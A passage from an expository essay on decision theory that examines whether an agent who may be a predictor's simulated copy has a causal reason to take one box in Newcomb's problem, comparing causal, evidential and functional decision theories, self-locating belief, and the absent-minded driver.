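Kovarik and colleagues also describe a case that somebody could build. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity only if the other does. Each gives a program to a third person, Cecile, who runs the nested simulations and donates up to $100,000 on behalf of each, according to what the outermost programs return. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so neither can detect whether it is an outermost program or a simulated one. Cecile would find it much harder to make the simulations convincing if the programs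 had access to their owners' online bank accounts, because she would have to simulate the banks as well.

### Announcements about what the copy chose

So far, the agent has been told how the predictor uses the copy's choice, but not what happened to the copy. Yudkowsky gives an example in which the agent is told both. Someone asks you to pick red or green, and tells you that a simulation of you, given this same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. If the simulation was accurate, it picked the colour you are about to pick, so whichever you choose, you can deduce that the other would have been better. Yudkowsky thought this problem was unsolvable and should stay that way, although he added that the details depend on how you think the simulator decided to tell you this.

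None of the three ways of ending the regress makes this announcement true for everyone who hears it. If the simulations stop anywhere, the innermost copy hears about an earlier victim who never existed. Writing the problem as a program doesn't help, because the text would have to contain the result of running the agent on that same text. With random stopping, the simulator can replace the report with a rule: "With probability e, I chose the fatal colour by tossing a coin. Otherwise I simulated you under this announcement, and made your choice the fatal colour." This is true at every level, but an agent who always picks the same colour survives only if the simulator tossed the coin and it selected the other colour. With e = 0.01, her chance of surviving is 0.5%. If she chooses by tossing her own coin at every level, it is 50%.

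The problem is worse if the simulator names the colour. Suppose it tells the agent, "A simulation of you that heard this same announcement picked red and got shot." This can be true only if the agent picks red on hearing it. But a sensible agent avoids a colour she has just heard was fatal, so a truthful simulator can't make this announcement to her. The same applies if the announcement names green.

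## Why an agent who may be the copy has a causal reason to take one box

The causal argument for taking both boxes assumes that the predictor has already filled them. An agent who may be the copy can't be sure of that. If she is the copy, the predictor is still waiting to see what she does, and her choice will cause the opaque box to be full or empty. So a follower of CDT may have a reason to take one box without accepting EDT or any of the logical decision theories.

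Aaronson published this argument on his blog in 2005, as a way to "pocket the $1,000,000, yet still believe the future doesn't affect the past". Several people seem to have found it independently. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also credits a 2006 paper by Radford Neal and a 2016 forum post by Jessica Taylor. A mathematics student made the argument in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* before hearing of any of these versions. Neal replied with a reference to his paper, where the argument appears in a section on the dangers of fantastic assumptions.

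The argument needs four premises:

- The predictor runs a copy of the agent, and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the copy takes one box.
- The agent can't tell whether she is the original or the copy.
- If she is the copy, she still wants the original to get as much money as possible.
- She follows CDT. She works out what each act would cause if she were the original and what it would cause if she were the copy, and weights the two by how likely she thinks each is.

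### How likely she must think it

Let q be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that she is the copy. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. The original takes that box in any case, so this makes the original $1,000,000 richer whether she goes on to take one box or two. If the agent is the original, she can't change what is in the boxes, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value if

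$$q \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-q) \times 1{,}000,$$

which is true whenever q is greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. With q = 1/2, one-boxing is better by $499,500, as Cooper and colleagues calculate. Which credence is right is a separate question, but almost any answer that takes the copy seriously will be above 1/1001.

The agent doesn't need to predict her counterpart's choice. The student in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the counterpart is equally likely to take one box or two and that, if the agent is the original, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. With q = 1/2, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. Even chances are an odd assumption, since a good copy nearly always chooses as the original does, but any other probability would raise or lower both figures by the same amount.

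The threshold depends on the prizes. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a page from a research programme in fundamental physics, describes an automaton that wants as many puppies as possible. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor foresaw that the automaton would open only A, and otherwise one. The automaton and its simulation receive the same inputs and reason identically, and neither knows which it is. *Newcomb's Paradox* concludes that both should open only A, because the simulation's choice determines what goes into the boxes. This argument is incomplete, because the automaton outside the simulation would still get one more puppy by opening both. Opening only A gains two puppies if the chooser is the simulation and loses one if it isn't, so it is the better choice only if q, the chooser's credence that it is the simulation, is greater than 1/3. A credence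 of 1/2 is high enough, but 1% is too low, though it would be more than enough in Newcomb's problem.

Some readers of the student's post objected that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. The student replied that no causation runs backwards in time, because only the copy's choice affects the prediction, and the copy chooses before the prediction is made. The one unusual feature is that neither agent knows which one she is. Another commenter thought this was just an extreme case of an ordinary kind of uncertainty that CDT handles without trouble. For example, you might know that you are descended from somebody famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

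Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a CDT agent should commit to one-boxing before the predictor observes her, and even pay to do so if necessary, because the commitment still affects what goes into the box. Robin Hanson made much the same point in a comment to Aaronson, and called the problem a standard case of preferring different things at different times. Aaronson answered that Newcomb's problem is strange because it makes the two moments identical. The copy chooses while the predictor is observing and the original chooses afterwards, and the agent can't tell whether she is the copy or the original.

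### Predictors that don't run a copy

If the predictor makes no copy, the agent can't be one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, considers a predictor that relies on the agent's genes or on observations of many people much like her. An agent who knows that the predictor works this way has q = 0, so under CDT she should take both boxes.

The student, much like Aaronson, answers that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. But even if an agent could base her choice on anything in her mind, the predictor only has to be right about what she actually does. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that his solution might defeat itself, because if it became famous, the predictor could stop simulating people and check whether they had heard of the solution and accepted it. They would then have no reason to think they were copies, and under causal decision theory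 (CDT) they should take both boxes.

An agent who isn't told the predictor's method is in a different position, because the threshold is so low. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor simulates people. Her credence that she is the copy should then be between about 0.5% and 1%, depending on how she counts, which is at least five times the threshold. She would be justified in taking both boxes only if she were at least 99.8% sure that the predictor doesn't simulate.

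A predictor that uses a copy needn't be infallible either. Cooper and colleagues consider one that is right 75% of the time. It could toss a coin, simulate the agent if the coin lands tails, and otherwise decide at random whether to fill the box. The agent's credence that she is the copy is then a quarter or a third, again depending on how she counts, and CDT still recommends one box. But a predictor could achieve the same record without using a copy, and she couldn't tell from the record which kind she was facing.

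A simulation may also be too coarse for the agent to be the copy. If the predictor models only her views on decision theory, and the model has no beliefs or experiences, she can apparently rule out being the model by noticing that she has them.

### Copies that want something else

The agent's reason to one-box also disappears if the copy doesn't care what the original gets. Carlsmith imagines a copy that knows the predictor will shut it down as soon as it has chosen, so it has nothing to gain from either choice. The original gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. By CDT, an agent who cares only about herself and doesn't know which of the two she is should therefore take both, however likely she thinks it is that she is the copy.

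Aaronson dealt with this by assuming that even in a simulated world, the agent's goal is to maximise what her real-world self earns. The student called the same assumption a possible failure point, though it seemed like something one would want to build into an agent. The assumption is natural for some aims, such as funding a hospital, which the agent would want whether or not she is the copy. It may not hold if she wants to spend the money on her own holiday.

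The agent doesn't have to care about the original very much, however. Suppose that, as the copy, she values a dollar for the original at w times what she would value it at if she were the original. One-boxing then wins if

$$q \times w \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-q) \times 1{,}000.$$

With q = 1/2, w only has to be greater than 0.001, which means the copy has to care more than a thousandth as much about the original as about itself. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies only to an agent who cares almost exclusively about whichever individual she turns out to be. Such agents are possible, and as Carlsmith says, decision theorists don't usually tell people what to want.

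A selfish agent has no causal reason to take one box if the predictor lets the copy keep simulated money from simulated boxes that are already full or empty. She then gains by taking both boxes, whether she is the original or the copy.

In a LessWrong discussion of the argument, one commenter suggested that the predictor could exploit this dependence on aims by simulating an agent who follows the same decision procedure as the original but wants something else. Suppose the original wants money for the hospital, while the simulated agent wants only its own simulated money and takes both boxes. If the original knows this, she can tell from her own aims that she isn't the simulated agent. By CDT she then takes both boxes too, and the prediction is correct. Somebody replied that the predictor's method is irrelevant. The agent knows only that the predictor is always right, and the world would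 look the same to her if the predictor were a perfect simulator, so she may as well treat it as one. This reply might suit an EDT agent, who needs only the correlation between her choice and the prediction. But a CDT agent needs to know what her choice would cause, and if no copy shares her aims, her choice doesn't cause the box to be filled.

### What counts as a copy

A commenter on *Omega lies* objected that CDT has no rule for what counts as a copy. A CDT agent needs such a rule because q depends on which things she thinks she might be, and she can use CDT to choose only after she has settled that.

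Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He admits that this looks circular, but argues that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Cooper and colleagues suggest something similar for the single choice at hand, that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves or functions. If she believes that the prediction will match her action exactly, she should perhaps treat it as an exact copy of herself, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her.

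This would answer the objection about predictors that run no copy, but it may count too many things as copies. A gene test that was always right would count as a copy of the agent. In the smoking lesion case, an agent who thought the lesion matched her choice just as reliably would seem to have to wonder whether she was the lesion. She would then refuse to smoke, the result that led many people to reject EDT.

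A stricter rule would count only agents who perceive exactly what she perceives, but this can exclude too many agents. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can look down and see which one she is, so under CDT she should betray the other, even though shoe colour doesn't affect how either twin reasons.

Cooper and colleagues therefore look for beliefs about who she is that would lead a CDT agent to follow the policy she would have chosen in advance, whether or not anybody simulates her. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora decides twice, taking a drug in between that makes her forget the first decision. Dorothea believes that Theodora's chance of cooperating is a particular function of her own. The function would be the same if, for each decision, Theodora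 ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. So Dorothea can reason as if she were one of these six simulations with probability 6/7. Her best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is then stable under CDT, meaning that if she expects to follow it, she has no causal reason to do anything else. But CDT doesn't single this policy out, because always betraying Theodora is also stable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy she could have.

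The approach also requires that a small change in the agent's probabilities never suddenly changes what others do. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such sudden changes, CDT does not permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about who the agent is. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide at random, so its behavior changes suddenly if even slight randomness counts.

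### Whether this rescues causal decision theory

Carlsmith concludes that uncertainty about who you are can't save CDT. He relies on cases without simulations or with selfish copies, and on a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect, deterministic copies of one AI system. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Neither knows which copy it is, but either way, sending the million costs it $1,000 and brings it nothing. Under CDT, both therefore take the thousand, though both could have had a million. Carlsmith thinks this is crazy, since each is certain to do what the other does.

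He also doubts that people are persuaded to one-box by the possibility that they are being simulated. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money as often as he likes, trying every trick he can think of, and finding that the box is full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both. After that, he would take one box for real money without thinking about simulations.

The best reply is to claim less for the argument. Carlsmith concedes that CDT allows one-boxing if the predictor simulates the agent and she cares about the original even when she is the copy. That is enough to show that the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a detailed copy doesn't by itself refute CDT. The point about practice runs doesn't affect this, because an argument can be sound even if it isn't what convinces people. The twins case is harder to answer. Each twin could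 reason, in the style of Cooper and colleagues, that it may be whatever decides the other twin's action. But it would then have to want money for the twin it might not be, and Carlsmith has stipulated that it doesn't.

A CDT agent also gives money away in the Adversarial Offer, a problem devised by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can have predicted at most one purchase, so the buyer must think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so he loses $0.25 on average. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, a CDT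 agent will pay, although he could keep all his money by turning down both offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't consider a buyer who thinks he may be the seller's simulation. They mention copying only to show that the seller can predict the buyer. If he is a deterministic program, she can read his source code, and if he is some other deterministic agent, she could in principle emulate him atom by atom.

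Suppose that she does this, and that the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the copy and cares only about the original's money. Let p be his probability that his counterpart buys the first box. If he is the original, buying that box is worth 3(1 − p) − 1 dollars, or 2 − 3p. If he is the copy, buying it makes the seller leave it empty, which costs the original 3p dollars on average. Compared with buying nothing, buying the first box is therefore worth

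$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2-3p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(3p) = 1 - 3p.$$

So he buys a box if he thinks it less than one-third likely that his counterpart buys the same one. If he expects both of them to buy nothing, buying either box looks like a good deal. If he expects both of them to buy the first box, he prefers the second. A deterministic buyer who can predict his own choice therefore always prefers a different one. If he does buy a box, it is empty, because an exact simulation of him bought the same one. He can do better if he randomises independently of his copy, in a way that the seller can't foresee. Choosing each box and neither with probability 1/3 is then stable, and earns him about $0.67 on average. But even an ordinary CDT buyer would make money if he could randomise like that. So, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the thought that he may be the copy doesn't protect a buyer who can't randomise this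 way, and who most needs the protection.

### One-boxing without the assumption

Logical decision theories don't need the agent to think she may be the copy, because they treat a prediction made by deduction like one made by simulation. Cooper and colleagues point out that, on the causal argument, the agent influences either her physical choice or the prediction, but never both, whereas an FDT agent treats herself as determining both at once.

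With a perfect predictor, she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and finds that one-boxing is better by $999,000. This is twice the $499,500 advantage that the CDT agent finds, because the CDT agent weights each effect of her choice by one half.

An FDT agent also one-boxes if she is selfish. Suppose she cares only about herself and may be the copy, which gets nothing whatever it does. If she is the copy, her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the original, which has probability 1 − q, one-boxing gains her $999,000 according to FDT and loses her $1,000 according to CDT. So for any q below 1, she should take one box according to FDT and both according to CDT.

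The commenter who proposed simulating an agent with different aims thought that this wouldn't stop the logical decision theories from one-boxing either. That is less clear, because it depends on whether an agent who reasons the same way about different goals is running the same decision function. Followers of these theories have no general rule for deciding this, just as CDT has no general rule for copies.

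## How likely you are to be the copy, and how to count several copies

If the predictor runs one copy, a CDT agent who cares about the original's money should take one box whenever her credence that she is the copy is above 1/1001. People who discuss the argument often put this credence at one half without saying why. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for one half in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), using a case about a villain on the moon.

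In Elga's thought experiment, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has made a duplicate of him, Dup, who is in a replica of his battlestation and has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil. It will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Both men are reading the message, so it begins "Dear Sir", with an apology for not using a name. Like the list of roles that an honest predictor could read out, it refers to both men in the third person. Elga concludes that each reader should think it equally likely that he is Dr. Evil or Dup, and that Dr. Evil should therefore surrender.

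### The argument for even odds

According to Elga's indifference principle, two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and nobody in them could tell them apart. He defends it with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, as he knew they would, and the next morning both men wake in indistinguishable states. Let a be the credence Al should have when he wakes that he is Al.

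Elga then adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al whatever the result, so it shouldn't affect a. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%.
- If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

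The first two claims make the coin independent of who he is. His credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is then 0.1a, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − a). The last claim therefore requires

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1,$$

which is true only if a = 1/2.

Elga defends the last claim with a variant in which only one man wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is exactly what the last claim supposes. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin, because he was always sure that somebody would wake up in this state. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would think "I made it!" and conclude that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate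 would reason the same way after tails, and he would be wrong.

The equation shows how much the argument depends on this variant. Given the other two claims, the last one is true only if the two men are equally likely, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can doubt the last claim just as much. But someone who doubted it because he was 90% sure of being Al would have to think, just because he woke up, that a coin with a 10% chance of heads was as likely as not to have landed heads.

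The principle applies only within a single possible world. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to being yourself and to being a brain in a vat in another possible world, even if the two would feel the same. So an agent who knows that the predictor runs exactly one copy should give credence 1/2 to being the copy. An agent who isn't sure whether the predictor runs any copies needs a further rule.

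Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as him and each due to be tortured if it surrenders. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Adding copies matters less to an agent who cares only about the original's winnings. If somebody adds a million copies whose choices have no effect, her credence that she is the predictor's copy and her credence that she is the original both fall to about one in a million. The two are still equally likely, so one-boxing is still the better choice.

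### Evidence that only the original has

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga's principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has such a reason to assign a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the question about the attack. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1.

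Weatherson shows how the coin could become uncertain too by describing a gambler, Mack, who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. His neighbour Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. She hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her credence about the die, which was exactly 1/6, becomes as vague as her credence about the horse. Similarly, if Al wakes up in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

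A vague credence doesn't make much difference in Newcomb's problem. If the agent's range for being the copy is 0.2 to 0.8, one-boxing is better at every value in it. The causal argument fails to give an answer only if the range extends below 1/1001, as the range from 0 to 1 does.

Weatherson also considers infinitely many duplicates. If the agent has equal credence in being each one, that credence must be zero, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. But she is certain that she is one of the duplicates, so her credences violate countable additivity. This rule says that the probability that some possibility on a list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities, even when the list is infinite. An agent in an endless chain of simulations would have the same problem.

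Duplicates that differ slightly cause another difficulty. Weatherson imagines a thousand copies of a student, Dakota, in cells whose colours run gradually through green, blue, red and yellow and back to green. No two neighbouring cells look different, so by Elga's principle Dakota should think she is equally likely to be in either of them. It follows that she is as likely to be in a red cell as a green one, though she can see that her walls are green. To avoid this, Weatherson suggests treating two predicaments as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments.

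A more basic objection is that the original and the copy may have different evidence even though everything seems the same to both. Weatherson raised this in 2003, in *Are You a Sim?*, against Nick Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated. On one view of evidence, somebody who sees a dagger has different evidence from somebody who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. On another, which Weatherson takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, our evidence consists of what happens to our sense organs. A simulated person has no eyes, so her evidence can't include the stimulation of her eyes. On either view, a person could have evidence that she is not simulated, and a simulated person could lack that evidence without noticing. Weatherson doesn't argue for either view. He concludes only that someone who is very confident of being human isn't necessarily irrational.

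If one of these views is right, the original and the copy can hear the same words without learning the same facts. When the predictor says "I have already filled the boxes", the original may come to know that the boxes are filled, while the copy only comes to believe it. If false beliefs don't count as evidence, all of the copy's evidence is true, and the original's evidence may still rule out being the copy. But the predictor still isn't honest, because it told the copy something false and the copy believed it. The third-person list of roles avoids this problem, because the original and the copy can both know everything on it.

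Better evidence doesn't make the original any richer either. Suppose her evidence justifies her in being certain that she is the original, so, following CDT, she takes both boxes. The copy reasons the same way and also takes both, although its certainty is mistaken. The predictor observes what the copy chooses, not whether its beliefs are justified, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The original's evidence that she is not the copy would also have to be nearly conclusive to defeat the causal argument for one-boxing. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that her evidence is no better than the copy's, her credence that she is the copy is still high enough for her to one-box.

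### When a coin decides how many copies there are

Two assumptions are common when an agent doesn't know how many others share her situation. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from the agents in her world who share her situation. (Some versions use a wider class of observers.) Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the possible agents in her situation, each weighted by the probability of its world. Doubling the number of such agents in a world therefore doubles that world's weight. Cooper and colleagues call the first rule halfing and the second thirding.

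Let P(w) be the probability of world w before she takes her own situation into account, and N(w) the number of agents there who share it. Her credence that she is one particular agent in w is

$$\frac{P(w)}{N(w)} \ \text{ (self-sampling)}, \qquad \frac{P(w)}{\sum_v P(v)\,N(v)} \ \text{ (self-indication)}.$$

If every possible world contains one original and one copy, N is always 2 and both formulas give P(w)/2. Summing over all the worlds gives a probability of 1/2 that she is the copy, on either assumption.

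The two assumptions disagree when the predictor runs a copy only if a fair coin lands tails, as the predictor that was right 75% of the time did. Under self-sampling, the agent has a 1/2 chance of being the original in the heads world, and a 1/4 chance each of being the original or the copy in the tails world. Under self-indication, each of these three possibilities has a probability of 1/3. The case has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. The argument for self-sampling is that the agent was going to face the boxes however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by facing them. The argument for self-indication is that if the predictor did this many times, only about a third of the agents who faced the boxes would be in runs where the coin landed heads.

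Both credences are high enough for a CDT agent to take one box, but the two assumptions can lead to different choices if simulation is very unlikely. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability s, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. The agent's credence that she is the copy is s/2 under self-sampling and s/(1 + s) under self-indication. If s is 0.15%, a CDT agent takes both boxes under self-sampling and one box under self-indication. An agent who planned in advance would choose one box, because doing so always costs $1,000 but adds a 0.15% chance of $1,000,000, which is worth $1,500 on average.

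Self-indication suits CDT because a CDT agent considers only what each choice causes. In the world with a copy, the copy's choice to take one box fills it and the original's choice to do the same gives up $1,000, so a CDT agent should count that world twice. An EDT agent already treats her choice as evidence of what her counterpart does, so counting that world twice would give it too much weight. The table shows how likely simulation must be before each kind of agent takes one box. Someone who plans in advance takes one box when s is above 0.1%.

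| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | s above about 0.2% | s above 0.1% |
| EDT | s above 0.1% | s above about 0.05% |

The two pairings that match the advance plan are EDT with self-sampling and CDT with self-indication. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies general forms of both pairings as alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance.

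### Two copies and one box

Now suppose the predictor always runs two copies and puts the million in the box only if both one-box. Every possible world then contains three agents, so on either assumption the agent's credence that she is a copy is 2/3. But she also has to predict what the other two will do.

Let p be the probability that another copy one-boxes. If she is a copy, one-boxing fills the box only if the other copy one-boxes too, so it is worth p × $1,000,000. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. By CDT she should one-box if

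$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times p \times 1{,}000{,}000 > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1{,}000,$$

which is true when p is greater than 1/2000. If she expects the others to one-box, so should she. If she is certain that they will two-box, she should two-box, because as a copy she can't get the box filled alone, and as the original she gains $1,000.

The possibility of being a copy therefore no longer determines the choice. An agent who knows that she always two-boxes expects her copies to two-box, so two-boxing is the better choice by CDT, and her original gets $1,000. An agent who knows that she always one-boxes has an equally good causal reason to one-box, and her original gets $1,000,000.

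Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are therefore both stable under CDT, which decision theorists call being ratifiable. One-boxing with probability 1/2000 is also ratifiable, because the agent is then indifferent between the two choices. This policy earns $999.75 on average, the lowest of any policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, describes a game with the same pattern. Two players each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the opponent follows the agent's own policy, three policies are ratifiable: always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3.

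With only two copies, it doesn't take much for a CDT agent to prefer one box. A chance of more than one in 2,000 that the other copy one-boxes is enough. The predictor can make it harder by running n copies and requiring all of them to one-box. If the others choose independently, she should one-box only when

$$p^{\,n-1} > \frac{1}{1000\,n}.$$

p must be above about 36% with ten copies and about 89% with a hundred. An FDT agent one-boxes however many copies there are, because it treats all the exact copies' choices as a single output.

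### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a similar problem in 1997, without a predictor. A driver on his way home comes to two identical intersections, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he continues past both. Like an agent who may be a copy, he has to make the same choice at both intersections.

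If the driver must choose between always exiting and always continuing, he should plan to continue, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he seems to have a reason to change his mind. According to *paradox of the absentminded driver*, he gives each intersection a probability of 1/2, so exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he had instead planned to exit, he would know he was at the first intersection, where continuing is better.

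He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his average payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Suppose he follows this plan. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so under self-indication his credences are 3/5 for the first and 2/5 for the second. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he is at the first intersection and continues, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the next. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well, and he has no reason to abandon the plan.

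Under self-sampling, the driver's credence that he is at the first intersection is 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so a CDT driver does have a reason to prefer continuing for certain.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in the conflict between what the driver plans and what he wants to do on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. The figures above fit that reply. The expected value is higher on the road (1.6) than when planning (4/3) because he faces two intersections on trips where he gets past the first, but the best plan is the same at both stages.

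### When the best policy is ratifiable

The driver's case is an instance of a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein, which Cooper and colleagues restate: every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable under CDT with self-indication. It requires the following conditions:

- Everything that depends on the agent's policy does so through exact copies, each of which draws its choice from that same policy.
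- The agent can randomise, and the draws at different points are independent.
- The policy is the same wherever she is in the problem, because she can't tell the points apart.
- All her copies value the final outcome as she does.
- Whatever policy she follows, the problem ends with probability 1, and she makes a finite number of choices on average.

The result also holds for agents who may observe different things at different points, provided their choice depends only on what they observe at the time.

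The converse isn't true, since a ratifiable policy can be a bad one. Suppose the driver gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both. His best policy is always to continue, but always exiting is also ratifiable. If he expects always to exit, he knows that he is at the first intersection and that if he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so he exits.

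Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) worked out which policies are ratifiable under the same conditions. According to Cooper and colleagues' restatement, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the agent's average winnings, to a first approximation. For a choice between one box and two, this depends on the slope of her average winnings W(p), where p is her probability of one-boxing. A policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 is ratifiable if the slope there is zero. Always two-boxing is ratifiable if the slope at p = 0 is zero or negative, and always one-boxing is ratifiable if the slope at p = 1 is zero or positive.

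| The predictor fills the box if | Average winnings W(p), in dollars | Ratifiable p | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only copy one-boxes | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| both of two copies one-box | 1,000,000p² + 1,000(1 − p) | 0, 0.0005 and 1 | 1 |
| at least one of two copies one-boxes | 1,000,000(1 − (1 − p)²) + 1,000(1 − p) | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |

The worst policy in the two-copy problem is ratifiable because W has zero slope at its lowest point as well as at a peak.

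If the predictor fills the box when at least one of the two copies one-boxes, the best policy is to two-box with probability 1 in 2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing. This requires the copies to choose independently, a condition that Cooper and colleagues show can't be relaxed in general. Suppose the predictor also reproduces the agent's random numbers, so that she and her two copies always choose alike. The best policy is then always to one-box, but it isn't ratifiable. If she expects the others to one-box, she thinks the box will be full whatever she does, and that she gains $1,000 by taking both if she is the original. An agent who can't randomise has no ratifiable policy in this problem. Always one-boxing fails for the same reason, and always two-boxing fails because if she expects the others to two-box, she has a causal reason to one-box.

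## Cases in which the copy must be shown something false

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without seeing into the opaque box, so an honest predictor can describe the rules to a copy in the third person and still learn how the agent would choose. In some other problems, the predictor must learn what the agent would do if she saw or was told something specific. A predictor that uses simulation then has to show or tell the copy the same thing, whether or not it turns out to be true.

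The copy has to see the money, because the predictor can count on the copy and the original to choose alike only if both have the same input. If the predictor instead read out the rules and asked, "What would you do if you could see a million dollars in the box?", the copy could only forecast its own choice. Someone may sincerely expect to leave $1,000 behind and then change her mind when she is looking at it.

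### Boxes the agent can see into

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the second box holds the million if and only if the predictor believes that she would take only that box if she saw that both were full. In Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the predictor finds this out by simulating the agent. It shows the simulated copy a full box, and fills the original's box if the copy leaves the thousand.

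The problem resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded man only if the driver foresees that the man will pay him $1,000 once they reach town. The man is already safe when the time comes to pay, just as an agent who sees the million already has it in front of her when she chooses.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes on seeing the million. A good predictor foresees this, so these agents nearly always find the second box empty. An FDT agent would take only the second box. Suppose an agent takes the thousand whenever the second box is empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing it full. If she would take only the second box on seeing the million, she gets 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average. If she would take both, she gets $11,000 on average, as she would with an opaque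 box.

Schwarz objects that this is the wrong comparison. An agent who sees both sums would get both by taking both boxes. FDT instead has her ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking both, which is a hypothesis about much more than her present choice.

Under Drescher's rule with a perfect simulation, what the agent can infer from seeing the million depends on how she would respond to it. If she would take both boxes, her copy does so and the predictor leaves the original's box empty, so she sees a full box only as the copy. If she would take one box, she sees a full box both as the copy and as the original.

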